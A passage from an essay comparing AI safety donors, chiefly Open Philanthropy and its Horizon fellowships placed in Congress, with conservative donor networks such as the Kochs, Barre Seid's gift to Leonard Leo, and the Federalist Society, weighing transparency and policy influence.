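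According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Skocpol describes Trump's presidency as an uneasy combination of the Koch network and a separate popular movement. Voters in that movement disagreed with the Kochs about trade and immigration, and the network could not change their minds with money. AI safety donors could face the same problem, because many people who now fear AI care more about jobs or children than about extinction.

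### Barre Seid's $1.6 billion

The conservative legal movement's success eventually attracted much larger donations. *Inside The Right's Historic Billion-Dollar Dark Money Transfer* (Perez, Kroll and Elliott, 2022) reported that Barre Seid, a 90-year-old Chicago manufacturer, had given $1.6 billion to a nonprofit run by Leo. It was the largest known gift to a political advocacy group in US history, and about three times what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025.

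Seid avoided up to $400 million in taxes by giving stock, according to Moneylife's *How a Secretive US Billionaire Handed His Fortune*. That is close to the $381 million in federal tax he would have owed if he had sold the shares and all $1.6 billion had been taxable gain. Leo's group, the Marble Freedom Trust, did not have to disclose its name, directors or address because it was set up as a trust rather than a corporation. A report quoted by the Election Law Blog found no sign that any of this broke the law.

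Leo received the money in 2021, according to ProPublica, after Trump had appointed three justices, so the gift can't explain those appointments. It does show how earlier donors' support can lead to later gifts. House Administration Committee Democrats' *Leonard Leo used Federalist Society contact to obtain $1.6B donation* (2023) describes how Meyer introduced Seid to Leo, hoping for a gift to the Federalist Society. The Olin Foundation had spent its money, as its founder wished, and closed in 2005, but the society it had supported was still there to make the introduction.

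### The Horizon fellowships

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. US law allows nonprofits to fund such positions in government offices.

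Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could affect their backers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only the largest AI companies could afford. An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden the largest companies. Who is right depends on the details of a law, such as whether small companies would also need a license.

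Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity, so it is weak evidence that applicants were screened for their beliefs.

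Even if Zwetsloot's description is accurate, Horizon could influence policy. The Federalist Society takes no official positions, and Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, yet both helped change the courts. But nobody has measured Horizon's effect as Ash and colleagues measured Manne's. A researcher could compare the AI bills sponsored by members whose offices got a fellow with those sponsored by members whose offices wanted one but didn't get one, before and after the fellowships began.

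Horizon has grown since the report. In 2025 it said that its programs had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge, which supports Horizon, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. The fellowship may create lasting careers, or Horizon may select people who already wanted them.

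In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. According to Horizon, one fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at a House committee. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority for advanced chips. The Senate added his proposal to its annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with his bill. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were skeptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

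Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped that government would one day have enough experts of its own, but that has barely begun. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI until Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised such a job in October 2026. Until more members do the same, they will keep relying on fellows from Horizon and similar programs. One such program, TechCongress, placed 15 people in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

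### How AI safety donors differ

AI safety donors are more open than Seid was. A reporter could learn from public records that Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon, whereas Seid's gift became known only through leaked documents. But Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Grantable, a database of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through two charities that pass on other people's money, so outsiders can't tell who gave it. Some of it could also be from Moskovitz and Tuna.

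Grantees can be secretive too. Politico obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, shared a plan for licensing AI companies. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that it was not a RAND report. RAND later said he had wanted it kept private because it was not yet final.

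The Kochs' business interests were more obvious, since a company that refines oil gains from weaker environmental rules, but they did not simply lobby for business. *Billionaires against Big Business* (Skocpol 2016) compared how the Koch network and the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, scored votes in Congress from 2007 to 2014, and found a growing number of disagreements. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his investment in Anthropic would go "entirely" to his philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, Anthropic's success won't make him richer, but it will give him more money to give away and more influence.

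Conservative donors also had an ally in the Republican Party. When a Republican won the White House, the movement's lawyers could expect jobs and judgeships. The AI safety movement has supporters in both parties, so it can still find lawmakers willing to listen when control of Congress changes. But neither party depends on it, and since September 2026 the White House has treated it as an enemy.

The largest difference is time. The Federalist Society was 40 years old when the Supreme Court ended the right to abortion, while Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety only in 2015 and Horizon is four years old. It is too early to say that the AI safety donors have failed to change policy. But many of them expect dangerous AI within a few years, so they can't wait for today's students to become judges or senators. They can pay for advisers now, though advisers often leave when the politician they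 work for loses an election, while the judges who took Manne's course had their jobs for life.
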